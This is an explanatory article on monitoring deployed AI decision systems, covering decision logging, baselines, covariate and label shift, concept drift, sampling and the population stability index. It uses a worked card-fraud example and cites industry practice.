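# Monitoring deployed AI decisions against statistical baselines and ground truth

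## Why do deployed AI systems need their decisions monitored?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what it does once an organisation is using it. The system may be a predictive model that scores loan applications or reads X-rays, or a language model that answers customers. Its developers tested it before release, on the data and under the conditions of the time. Those conditions then change as patients get older, thieves adopt new methods, or an engineer in another department renames a database column. The system keeps producing decisions at the same speed, but some of them are now worse. To notice this, the organisation has to record the decisions and compare them with the pattern it expected, and with the true outcomes once those are known.

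The statistical methods for monitoring AI decisions come from manufacturing, where Walter Shewhart's control charts of the 1920s and 1930s helped manufacturers tell a faulty process from ordinary variation. Banks have long checked whether new loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build their credit scores. The engineering practices are newer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, traces them to DevOps, a way of building automated testing into software development that had taken shape by 2008. Machine-learning teams later adapted it as "MLOps".

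### What ordinary software monitoring misses

Operators of large web services already monitor them closely. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who run its services, lists four things to measure if a team can measure only four: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the machines are).

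A fraud model that no longer detects fraud can look fine on all four measures, because it still returns a well-formed score within milliseconds, even though the score is wrong. Google counts a "success" response with the wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end tests can detect one. An engineer can easily write such a test for a web page with fixed text, because they know what the page should contain, but nobody yet knows whether a payment made a second ago is fraudulent.

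*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses the common term "silent failures" for cases where a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. The review attributes these failures to the system's dependence on learned parameters and incoming data, as well as on code and servers. Problems with the parameters or data don't produce error messages.

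Practitioners described similar problems in seven focus groups held for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025). The 37 participants run such systems in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. One, at a financial technology firm, described mistakes in the rules that turn model scores into actions. The rule change is technically valid and "the system behaves normally, but logically the action wasn't correct". At an e-commerce company, a filter in a data-processing step discarded a quarter of the data, and the team noticed after a few months. The model was not at fault in either case, which is a good reason to monitor the final decisions as well as the model.

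The share of AI failures that stay hidden is hard to estimate. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents and counted 53% as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. This figure deserves little weight because a single author assembled the small sample, using a definition of AI failure broad enough to include Horizon, the UK Post Office accounting software that went into operation in 1999. Selection also biases the figure in both directions. The sample leaves out failures that nobody discovered, which lowers the silent share, but crashes that engineers fixed within the hour rarely end up in court documents, which raises it.

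### The card-fraud example

In an invented but plausible example, a bank runs a model that scores 10,000 card payments a day and flags 200 as suspicious. Of the flagged payments, 120 are fraudulent and 80 are legitimate. The model misses another 30 fraudulent payments.

| | Fraud | Not fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

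Three measures summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraud: 120 / 200 = 60%.
- Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags: 120 / 150 = 80%.
- The error rate is the share of all payments that the model gets wrong in either direction: (80 + 30) / 10,000 = 1.1%.

An error rate of 1.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a useless "model" that never flags anything would get only the 150 frauds wrong, an error rate of 1.5%. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, similarly warn that a model for a rare disease can reach high accuracy by predicting "negative" for everybody. A monitor for rare events therefore needs precision and recall as well as the error rate.

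In the example, the bank knows the true outcomes after 60 days, but real delays vary a lot. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working detection system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Some cases can take much longer. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a cardholder can dispute an unauthorised charge until 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement that shows it, and the issuer then has up to 90 days to resolve the dispute. Delays are even longer in other fields. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of loan defaults, which lenders learn about months after deciding to lend.

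Errors accumulate during the wait. By the time the first day's outcomes are complete, the model has scored 600,000 payments and, at its usual error rate, got 6,600 of them wrong. Suppose recall had dropped from 80% to 60% on the first day. The model would then miss 60 frauds a day instead of 30, adding 1,800 missed frauds before the bank had one full day of outcomes.

The example also assumes that the bank eventually learns whether each payment was genuine. But if it blocks a flagged payment, it may never find out.

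### The monitoring cycle

The work runs in a cycle: record, compare with a baseline, compare with ground truth, raise an alarm, investigate, act.

For each payment, the bank stores a snapshot of the input, the output, the system version and anything else needed to reconstruct the decision. It can immediately compare these snapshots with a baseline, the reference data or period that defines what inputs, outputs or error rates should look like. If the baseline is 200 flags a day and the model flags 400 on Tuesday, the bank knows by Wednesday that something has changed, but not what. One team that Leest and colleagues interviewed expects its model to predict a positive about 5% of the time, and treats a sudden jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with either the population or the model.

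The bank can learn more from ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which it judges a decision. Machine-learning practitioners also call this the label. The label delay, the time between a decision and the arrival of its ground truth, is 60 days here. As outcomes come in, the bank matches each to its snapshot and recalculates precision, recall and the error rate. While it waits, it can watch a proxy, an immediately available signal that stands in for ground truth, such as the model's own confidence.

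The monitor raises an alarm when a measurement goes beyond a limit. Some alarms will be false, meaning that nothing important has changed, and a team that receives too many false alarms starts to skim or ignore the real ones too.

Much of the labour goes into investigation. People trace the problem back through the system, looking for a code release, a configuration change or an altered data table that coincides with it. At the financial technology firm, a participant told Leest and colleagues of "a pretty busy two weeks" spent on a rise in false positives caused by a configuration change several steps upstream. The firm tracked its configuration versions but had not linked them automatically to its monitoring signals. Including a version number in every snapshot makes that link much easier to establish.

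Action can mean repairing the data, going back to an earlier model, retraining, or restricting what the system may do. It can also mean escalating a single decision, or the alarm itself, to a person with the authority to act. Naveed and colleagues stress that taking action depends on the organisation as much as on the statistics, since somebody has to be responsible for responding to the alarm.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

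Drift is any change over time in the data a system receives, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The probability of seeing a particular pair can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The standard kinds of drift differ in which of these probabilities change and which stay the same.

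Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, if the population around a hospital ages, its diagnostic model will be used on many more patients in their eighties, but an 80-year-old with given symptoms is as likely to be ill as before. Whether the model gets worse depends on how well it learned to diagnose patients of that age from the few examples it had.

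Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia model on X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

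If fraud in the card example doubles from 150 to 300 payments a day, and each kind of payment looks the same as before, the model still catches 80% of the frauds (240) and still wrongly flags about 0.8% of the genuine payments (about 79). Recall is unchanged, but the model now misses 60 frauds a day instead of 30, and its error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.4%. A bank that monitored only precision would conclude that things were going well, because precision rises from 60% to 75%.

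With concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), changes. For example, thieves may discover that the model rarely flags small supermarket purchases and switch to making those. A purchase that was almost certainly genuine last month is now much more likely to be fraudulent, though it looks identical. If the overall mix of payments stays the same, a fixed model will also produce the same mix of scores, so comparing inputs and outputs with a baseline won't reveal the change, and detecting it requires ground truth.

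These categories overlap, because label shift also changes p(y | x). During an epidemic, as Lipton and colleagues point out, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia. Under label shift, the change in the base rate accounts for the whole change in p(y | x), so an analyst who knows the new rate can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. No such correction repairs a model when thieves have changed their methods. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), researchers who study data streams commonly call every kind of change "concept drift", while others use "dataset shift" for the whole family. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

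The data sometimes can't show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states this for covariate shift and label shift, under its assumptions. Suppose that in January the pneumonia clinic has only X-rays without diagnoses, and many of them look like pneumonia. If this is covariate shift, an X-ray with a given appearance is as likely to come from a patient with pneumonia as it was in August, and the model's probabilities are still right. If it is label shift, the probabilities are too low. To tell which it is, the clinic needs either some confirmed diagnoses or outside knowledge, such as news of an outbreak.

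Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that data distributions shift constantly in practice, often without doing harm. The kind worth acting on is harmful shift, which raises the system's error or loss by more than a tolerance set in advance. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than the tolerance.

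### One bad decision and a change in the stream

On a normal day, the fraud model makes 110 mistakes. The bank may have to correct each one by refunding a customer or releasing a payment, but a single missed fraud is almost no evidence that the model has deteriorated. If recall slips from 80% to 70%, the model misses 45 frauds a day instead of 30. The additional 15 may look just like the others, so the bank has to count the missed frauds to detect the decline.

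Detecting a shift in the data and detecting a single abnormal case require different tools. The shift detectors that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly compare whole distributions, and cannot show whether a particular case is abnormal. Judging a single case is anomaly detection, which has its own methods.

A single error can be serious even when a system's overall statistics look normal. Bajaj recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, though the airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable. Checking that answer against the airline's actual policies before the chatbot sent it might have helped the passenger, but statistics on thousands of other answers would not have.

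Changes in a system's decisions can also be hard to detect from individual complaints. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's engineers initially struggled to distinguish user reports from normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persisted.

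Quality problems occurred again the following spring, this time in the coding tool Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three separate changes and dates the last fix to April 20, 2026. Each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so users reported very different symptoms.

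A monitor that looks only at the total can easily miss a failure in slices like these. Suppose 15 of the bank's 150 daily frauds happen at petrol stations, and the model normally catches 12 of them. If it stops catching any, overall recall falls only from 80% to 72%, and the error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.2%.

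## What should be recorded about each decision?

The bank can discover that its model has stopped catching fraud at petrol stations only if it stored the type of merchant with each payment. It has to choose what to store before it knows which failure to look for, and it often can't recover a missing field months later.

### A complete snapshot

In this invented record from the card-fraud example, a cardholder buys fuel, the model flags the payment, and an analyst releases it after a phone call.

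| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | D-004182 | Which decision is this, in every system that handled it? |
| Time | March 14, 2026, 14:31:07 UTC | What else changed around then? |
| Raw input | $64.20; petrol station; United States; card token C-5519 | What did the payment network send? |
| Transformed features | logarithm of amount 4.16; amount relative to the card's average 3.0; payments in past 24 hours 7 | What did the model receive? |
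| Versions | model 4.2; feature code 118; settings 57 | Did the problem begin with a release? |
| Score | 0.91 | Has the model's behaviour changed? |
| Threshold | 0.80, so flagged | Has someone changed the rule applied to the score? |
| Action | payment held, text message sent | What happened to the customer? |
| Human override | analyst 17 released it at 14:44 after a phone call | Did a person correct the system? |
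| Outcome key | payment reference 88120457 | Where will the true outcome turn up? |
| Outcome | empty until about May 13 | Was the model right? |

Each record should have separate fields for the score and the threshold. Suppose flags jump from 200 a day to 400. If the scores look the same as last week but the threshold has dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, the extra flags come from the changed setting, not the model. The bank can also use the stored scores to work out how many of last month's payments it would have flagged at any other threshold.

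In this example, the model was wrong and the bank correctly overrode it. Without the override field, the record would show only the final decision, "released", and the payment would look like one the model had approved. The count of false positives would be too low, and the model's precision would look better than it is. When an outcome is missing, the action field shows whether the report is merely late or whether the bank blocked the payment and so may never learn the outcome.

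The record needs an outcome key because the department that handles disputes files its reports under the payment reference, not under a decision ID such as D-004182. Without a shared key, someone has to match outcomes to decisions by amount and date, which leads to errors when a customer makes two identical purchases on the same day.

For a language model, the version field has to include the prompt (the standing instructions the organisation sends with each request) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is. For an agent, the record also needs a trace, which lists the agent's steps, tool calls and results in order.

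These fields are rarely stored in one place. One service computes the score, another applies the threshold, and the analyst works in a third. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran for NIST named logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. The review by Naveed and colleagues divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, agent workflows, the serving infrastructure, and the application where people use the output. None of its 94 sources covers monitoring for all five, and only eight cover four. Some systems don't have all five layers (a fraud model, for example, has no agent workflows), but most sources cover only one or two. An investigator who has the model's logs but not the application's can't see what happened to the customer.

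### Why keep both the raw and the transformed input?

A model seldom receives raw data. Code first turns each payment into features, the numbers that the model uses. Often one version of this code prepared the historical data for training, and another prepares live payments within milliseconds. If the two versions disagree, the model receives inputs that don't mean what they meant during training, a problem engineers call training-serving skew.

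Suppose an update to the live code starts passing amounts in cents. The model should receive the natural logarithm of 64.20, which is 4.16, but instead receives the logarithm of 6,420, which is 8.77. An analyst who has only the raw inputs will find nothing wrong, since customers are spending what they always spent. One who has only the features will see that amounts have shot up, but can't tell whether the code or the customers caused it. An analyst with both can run the training code on the stored raw payment, get 4.16 instead of the stored 8.77, and know that the live code is at fault. This comparison needs no true outcomes and hardly any statistics. The bank could repeat it every night on a thousand payments and investigate any mismatch.

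The bank has to save the features when it makes the decision, because recomputing them later may give different values. For example, the count of "payments in the past 24 hours" may change if a payment from that period reaches the database after the decision.

### Checks for broken data

Some faults are crude enough for a simple rule to catch. A schema lists the columns a system expects, along with each column's type, its acceptable values, and whether it may be empty. For card payments, the schema might require an amount between $0 and $10,000, a merchant type from the list of known codes, and a non-empty card token.

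*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a lender that trained a loan-approval model on applications that always included the applicant's age, then later made age optional on the form. A monitor compared the incoming data with the training data and alerted the team to the change. The paper also gives the example of an alert about a wrong number of columns. Another service might have stopped splitting a category into separate yes/no columns, and the quickest fix may then be to undo that service's latest release.

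These checks should run before any statistical comparison because broken data can produce convincing but false statistics. Suppose 5% of payments start arriving without an amount, and the feature code fills the gap with zero. The average amount falls by about 5%, so the bank could conclude from a drift test that customers are spending less. A completeness check on the raw data would find 500 empty values in the amount column that day. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*, which presents an open-source library for such checks, warns that replacing missing entries with default values can change a model's predictions. The snapshot should therefore store an empty field as empty, whatever value the model received instead.

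A schema can't catch a wrong value that falls within the allowed range. An amount of 6,420 is under the $10,000 limit, so the schema would miss a mix-up of dollars and cents in most payments. It also can't detect missing rows. At the e-commerce company where a filter discarded a quarter of the data, every remaining row may have been valid, and only a row count would have revealed the loss.

Schemas also go out of date and then cause false alarms. A new type of merchant, for example, violates the schema until somebody adds it to the list. This is a burden in a system with hundreds of columns, and researchers have tried to reduce it. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of an automatic method at a large technology company, where the precision of its alarms was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Deequ can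 propose rules from existing data, which saves work, but someone still has to read the proposals. If the data already contain a fault, a rule learned from them may treat the fault as normal.

A payment that fails a check still needs an answer within milliseconds. The bank can fall back on a simple rule or pass the payment to an analyst. Either way, the bank should record the failed check in the snapshot. Otherwise, the payment will later count as an ordinary model mistake.

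### Two production systems

Google released the open-source library TensorFlow Data Validation in September 2018. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018), the launch post, explains that machine-learning data are usually too large for people to inspect and often arrive continuously in big chunks. The library computes summary statistics for a batch of data, proposes a schema from them, and compares later batches with that schema. TensorFlow's documentation lists missing features, out-of-range values and wrong types among the anomalies it detects. Developers can also limit how far live data may differ from training data, or one batch from the next.

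*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), a paper by researchers behind the library, justifies this effort by arguing that errors in the input can cancel out any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm. The library is still in use. The package index piwheels dates version 1.17.0 of *tensorflow-data-validation* to June 2025, and depscope, another index, lists version 1.21.0 with about 18,000 downloads a week. But the library examines data that an organisation has already stored, so the logging has to be built separately.

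Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, launched in December 2019, included the logging. It watched models that customers ran on Amazon's cloud platform. Nigenda and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The server that ran the model wrote each request and response to its own disk.
2. A separate program watched the disk and uploaded the files in batches to cloud storage, in one folder per hour. All times were in UTC, which avoids the missing and repeated hours when clocks change.
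3. The customer attached an identifier to each request and later uploaded the true outcomes with the same identifiers.
4. A scheduled job joined outcomes to predictions and saved the result, so that other tools could use it too.
5. Another job compared the data with the customer's rules and sent any violations to an alarm service.

The upload was separate from the prediction, so logging never delayed a customer's payment. Amazon's engineers found that turning on the recording changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. The analysis ran hourly, with a random delay of up to twenty minutes so that thousands of jobs did not all start on the hour.

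The design recorded only what entered and left the model's server, so customers could switch it on without changing their code. But many customers sent compressed data, or data that their server would transform before the model used it, and the monitor couldn't analyse either directly. Amazon added a step where customers could run their own code on the data first, and almost half of them came to rely on it. That code reconstructs what the features should have been, but doesn't prove that the model received them, so the monitor could still miss a fault like the one with the cents.

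AWS's current documentation, *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describes another limit. When the disk gets too full, recording stops so that predictions can continue, which is the right priority for most businesses. AWS advises customers to keep disk use below 75%. However, the gaps may well fall in the busiest hours, when the remaining records are least representative. A simple way to detect gaps is to compare the number of records in the log with the server's own count of requests. If the server handled 10,000 payments and the log holds 9,400, the bank knows that 600 are missing before it relies on any percentage calculated from the log.

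Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026, and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. As a replacement, AWS offers sample code that customers run and adapt themselves, built around the open-source monitoring library Evidently AI. One sample, for a card-fraud model, sends each prediction to a queue, stores it in a searchable table, and uses an identifier to match it with an outcome that arrives later. The basic architecture is the same as Model Monitor's, but customers have to maintain more of it.

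### Logging everything or taking a sample

If each snapshot is two kilobytes, the bank's 10,000 payments a day come to 20 megabytes, or about 7 gigabytes a year. That fits on a memory stick, so the bank doesn't need to discard anything to save space. A payment network with 100 million transactions a day would need 200 gigabytes daily, and records of long conversations or images are far bigger. Organisations of that size often keep only a random sample.

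A random sample works well for common events and badly for rare ones. Suppose a fault affects 10 of the 10,000 decisions a day, and the bank keeps 1% of its records at random. Each faulty decision has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 10%.

The bank would wait about ten days on average for its first example, and a single odd record seldom looks like a pattern. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one example on a given day, the bank would have to keep about 26% of all records.

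Stratified sampling can catch more faults with the same amount of storage. The bank divides its payments into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose that 300 of the daily payments are made at petrol stations, and that these include all ten faulty decisions. If the bank takes half of its 100 records from petrol stations and half from everything else, the chance of catching at least one faulty decision rises from 10% to about 84%. But the bank has to guess the right group. If the faulty decisions are all elsewhere, the chance drops to about 5%, half that of plain random sampling. Sensible strata therefore follow known risks: flagged payments, overrides, failed data checks, scores just below the threshold, and the first days of a new model version.

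The bank also has to store each record's sampling rate. In this scheme, each petrol-station record represents 6 payments and every other record represents 194. An analyst who forgot to weight the records by these numbers would conclude that half of all payments are made at petrol stations.

Sampling can also leave records incomplete when several services each keep their own logs. If three services independently keep 1% of their records, only one decision in a million has a complete record. The services can all keep the same decisions if they choose them by applying the same formula to each decision's identifier. Applying the formula to the card token instead keeps the full history of each sampled card, which helps with fraud that shows only in a sequence of payments.

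Late outcomes are a stronger reason not to sample too early. The model misses 30 frauds a day, and the bank only learns later which payments they were. A 1% sample taken the same day will include one of them about once every three days. If the bank keeps every record until the outcomes arrive, it can then save all the frauds, disputes and overrides, and keep only a sample of the thousands of uneventful payments.

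Storing summaries instead of individual decisions also saves space, and the summaries still cover every decision. Nigenda and colleagues use summaries called sketches. To track an average, each server stores only the count and sum of each hour's values. Adding these up across servers or hours and dividing the total sum by the total count gives the exact average for any period. An exact median requires storing every value, but a sketch can return a number between the 49th and 51st percentiles, which is usually good enough. For that accuracy, a sketch needs room for roughly 100 values, whereas a random sample needs about 10,000. In general, for an error of ε, storage grows as 1/ε for the sketch and 1/ε² for the sample.

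If the ten faulty payments all lack a merchant code, an hourly count of missing codes will include every one of them. But someone must have set up that count beforehand, and it won't identify the affected payments. Model Monitor kept a sample alongside its sketches to answer questions the sketches weren't designed for, and combining the two seems the best choice when storing everything isn't practical.

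### What logs expose

Detailed logs are dangerous to customers for much the same reasons that they are useful to investigators. The example record contains no name, yet it places a particular cardholder at a petrol station at a particular minute. A few months of such records would show where someone lives, works and sees a doctor. Chatbot conversations can reveal even more. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and details of activity may allow outsiders to identify the user, even when an identifier reveals nothing by itself.

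Redaction removes or replaces the sensitive parts. An investigator loses little when a token replaces the card number, as long as the same card always gets the same token. If the token changes with every payment, nobody can see that one card made seven purchases in a day. Rounding the time to the nearest hour hides a burst of three payments in four minutes, and reducing the merchant to a category makes it impossible to trace a wave of fraud to a single tampered fuel pump. Free text is harder to redact, because software has to find the sensitive parts first. In an analysis of chatbot conversations that Rao and colleagues cite, detectors of personal data mostly missed sexually explicit storytelling, which can be intensely private without containing a name or an address.

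Restricting access leaves the data intact but slows down the people who need it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could examine while they looked for the cause of Claude's degraded answers. A bank could let analysts work freely with scores and features but require a recorded approval to see the raw payment. Outsiders face higher barriers. Rao and colleagues note that an organisation may be legally unable to share activity logs without users' consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing.

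Deletion protects customers most reliably, but its timing has to allow for the label delay. If the bank deletes its snapshots after 30 days, it can't match them to outcomes that arrive on day 60. Even 90 days may be too short, because under the US billing rules about six months can pass between a payment and the end of a dispute over it. Some laws also set minimum retention periods. A reasonable compromise is to delete the raw input and the card token once the outcome is final, and keep the features, score, versions and outcome for longer. The bank can then still measure how the model's accuracy changes over the years, but it can no longer check the old feature code against the raw payments.

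Organisations can also restrict analysts to aggregate figures. Rao and colleagues point to Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude. Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A total for a single customer is no longer anonymous, so a careful system suppresses any group below a minimum size. If the bank set that minimum at 20, its daily report would leave out the 15 frauds at petrol stations, which were the failure it most needed to see. A weekly report could include them, but the bank would find out several days later.

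## What counts as normal, and how is distance from it measured?

To compare its snapshots with a baseline, the bank has to choose which past data to use and how to express the difference as a number. Both choices matter because the same week of payments can look ordinary against one baseline and alarming against another.

### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
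| Training data | Checking whether live inputs resemble what the model learned from | Often unrepresentative on purpose |
| Validation data, which developers hold back from training to test the model | Checking scores and error rates | As old as the training data |
| A fixed period that staff have approved, such as the first month of use | Finding slow changes | Repeated alarms about legitimate changes |
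| A rolling window, such as the previous four weeks | Finding sudden changes | Slow decline becomes part of the baseline |
| The same season last year | Allowing for holidays and weather | Last year may have been unusual |

Training data can be a misleading baseline for two reasons. First, developers may have changed the mix of cases. Only 1.5% of the bank's payments are fraudulent, so its developers may add extra frauds to give the model enough examples. If half of the training payments were frauds, the bank would measure an enormous shift on the first day of use, even though its payments hadn't changed. Second, a model fits its training examples more closely than new ones, which makes its scores on them look too good. Validation data are fairer for scores and error rates, but they aren't always as similar to the training data as developers assume. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant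 difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly to the right.

An approved period of live use avoids both problems, though any fault that was already present at launch becomes part of "normal".

The choice between a fixed and a rolling baseline is harder. Suppose the share of the bank's payments in its highest risk band rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% at launch to 30% ten months later, and the bank investigates any change of more than three points. If it uses a rolling baseline and compares each month with the one before, it finds a one-point change each time and never investigates. If it uses a fixed baseline, the launch month, it investigates four months after launch.

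A rolling baseline can also eventually hide a sudden fault. If the mix-up of dollars and cents begins on a Monday, a seven-day window contains only faulty data by the following Monday. The alarm then stops even though the fault remains, and fixing the fault may set it off again.

Fixed baselines have the opposite problem. If the bank launches a student card in September, its customers will make more small payments than they did in the baseline month, and the monitor will flag the difference every day while the card exists. Someone has to decide that the change is legitimate and approve a new baseline. The bank should also keep the old baseline and record when and why it was replaced. Otherwise, a series of reasonable approvals can act like a slow rolling baseline and hide gradual change.

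Using both costs little once the snapshots exist: a rolling window for sudden changes, and a fixed period for gradual ones.

Neither works well in December, when people buy more and spend more per purchase. The bank can instead use last December as the baseline, ideally shifted by 364 days so that Mondays are compared with Mondays. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, also uses a year-old baseline as the example in its article *probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index*. Last year's scores may have come from an older model, but if the bank kept the features, it can run the current model on them and compare scores from the same model.

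### Baselines for subgroups

The bank could notice the failure at petrol stations within a day or two if it kept a separate baseline for them. Suppose the model normally flags 200 payments a day, including 20 at petrol stations, of which 12 are frauds. If it stops catching those 12, total flags fall to 188. A daily count of 200 varies by chance by about 14 (its square root), so 188 would not stand out. But flags at petrol stations fall from 20 to 8, where chance variation is only about 4.5. One such day is suspicious, and two in a row are hard to attribute to chance.

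Each group needs its own baseline because normal flag rates differ between groups. In this example, the model flags 6.7% of payments at petrol stations and 1.9% elsewhere. If petrol-station payments doubled to 600 a day while the daily number of payments stayed the same, total flags would rise to about 214 even though the flag rate in each group had not changed.

Changes can also cancel out in an average. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 loan applicants and then changed two of their characteristics. The share with no credit cards from other lenders fell from 50% to 30%, which raised the risk, and the share with no recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40%, which lowered it. The average predicted probability of default fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%. An analyst who looked only at that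 average would have concluded that the mix of applicants had not changed.

Checking ten features separately in each of 50 groups means 500 comparisons, many based on a handful of payments, and some will look odd by chance. It makes sense to start with the few groups where a failure would be costly or where the system has failed before.

### The population stability index

Banks most often measure the difference between two distributions with the population stability index, or PSI:

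PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Here p is the share of baseline decisions in a band, q is the current share, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. The two factors are both positive if a share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk. Their product is positive either way, so no band can cancel out another.

In the ten-month example, suppose the highest band grew at the expense of the lowest:

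| Risk band | Baseline p | Current q | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

The high-risk band has grown from 2,000 to 3,000 of the 10,000 daily payments. If analysts review every payment in that band, they now have 50% more work. The PSI is 0.063, below the customary limit of 0.1, so by that rule the change needs no attention.

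PSI is roughly proportional to the square of the change, which makes rolling baselines even weaker than they first appear. Each monthly step in this example is a tenth of the total change, but its PSI is about a hundredth of the PSI for the total change, or 0.0006, which is below any usual limit.

Changes in the rate of rare events also have little effect on PSI. If the model starts flagging 400 payments a day instead of 200, the flagged share goes from 2% to 4%, but the PSI for "flagged" against "not flagged" is only 0.014. The bank should watch a rate like this directly instead of waiting for PSI to reach 0.1.

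The result also depends on how analysts divide a continuous quantity, such as the payment amount, into bands. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the documentation for the statistics program Minitab, describes the usual method, which uses ten bands that each hold about a tenth of the baseline data. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an extreme example in which ten bands go from holding 10% each to holding alternately 5% and 15%. PSI is then 0.275, which by the customary rule means that the model is no longer valid. Merging neighbouring bands leaves five that each hold 20% both before and after the change, so PSI is zero.

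An empty band causes a different problem, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. In the simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues, the baseline had no customers in the highest band for outstanding debt. When a few appeared later, PSI became infinite, although the underlying distribution had not changed. Software usually replaces zero with a small number. *Harbormaster* (2026), a design for detecting anomalies in shipping data, uses one in a million. The number chosen affects PSI. If 1% of payments now fall in a band that used to be empty, that band adds 0.092 to PSI when zero is replaced with one in a million, and 0.046 when it is replaced with one in ten thousand.

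PSI is the same in both directions. A move from 40/30/30 back to 50/30/20 also gives 0.063, although the bank would probably welcome that change.

### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 limits come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and thresholds of the population stability index (PSI) to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book, *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. The formula is older and is a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis didn't derive these thresholds from a tolerable amount of harm or a chosen rate of false alarms. Yurdakul's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), notes that people use them without reference to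 error rates.

The origin of the 0.2 limit is less clear. Minitab's documentation calls two distributions "severely different" at 0.2. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) describes 0.2 as the typical limit in financial services but observes that such rules lack theoretical grounding. The 0.2 limit may be a stricter version of 0.25.

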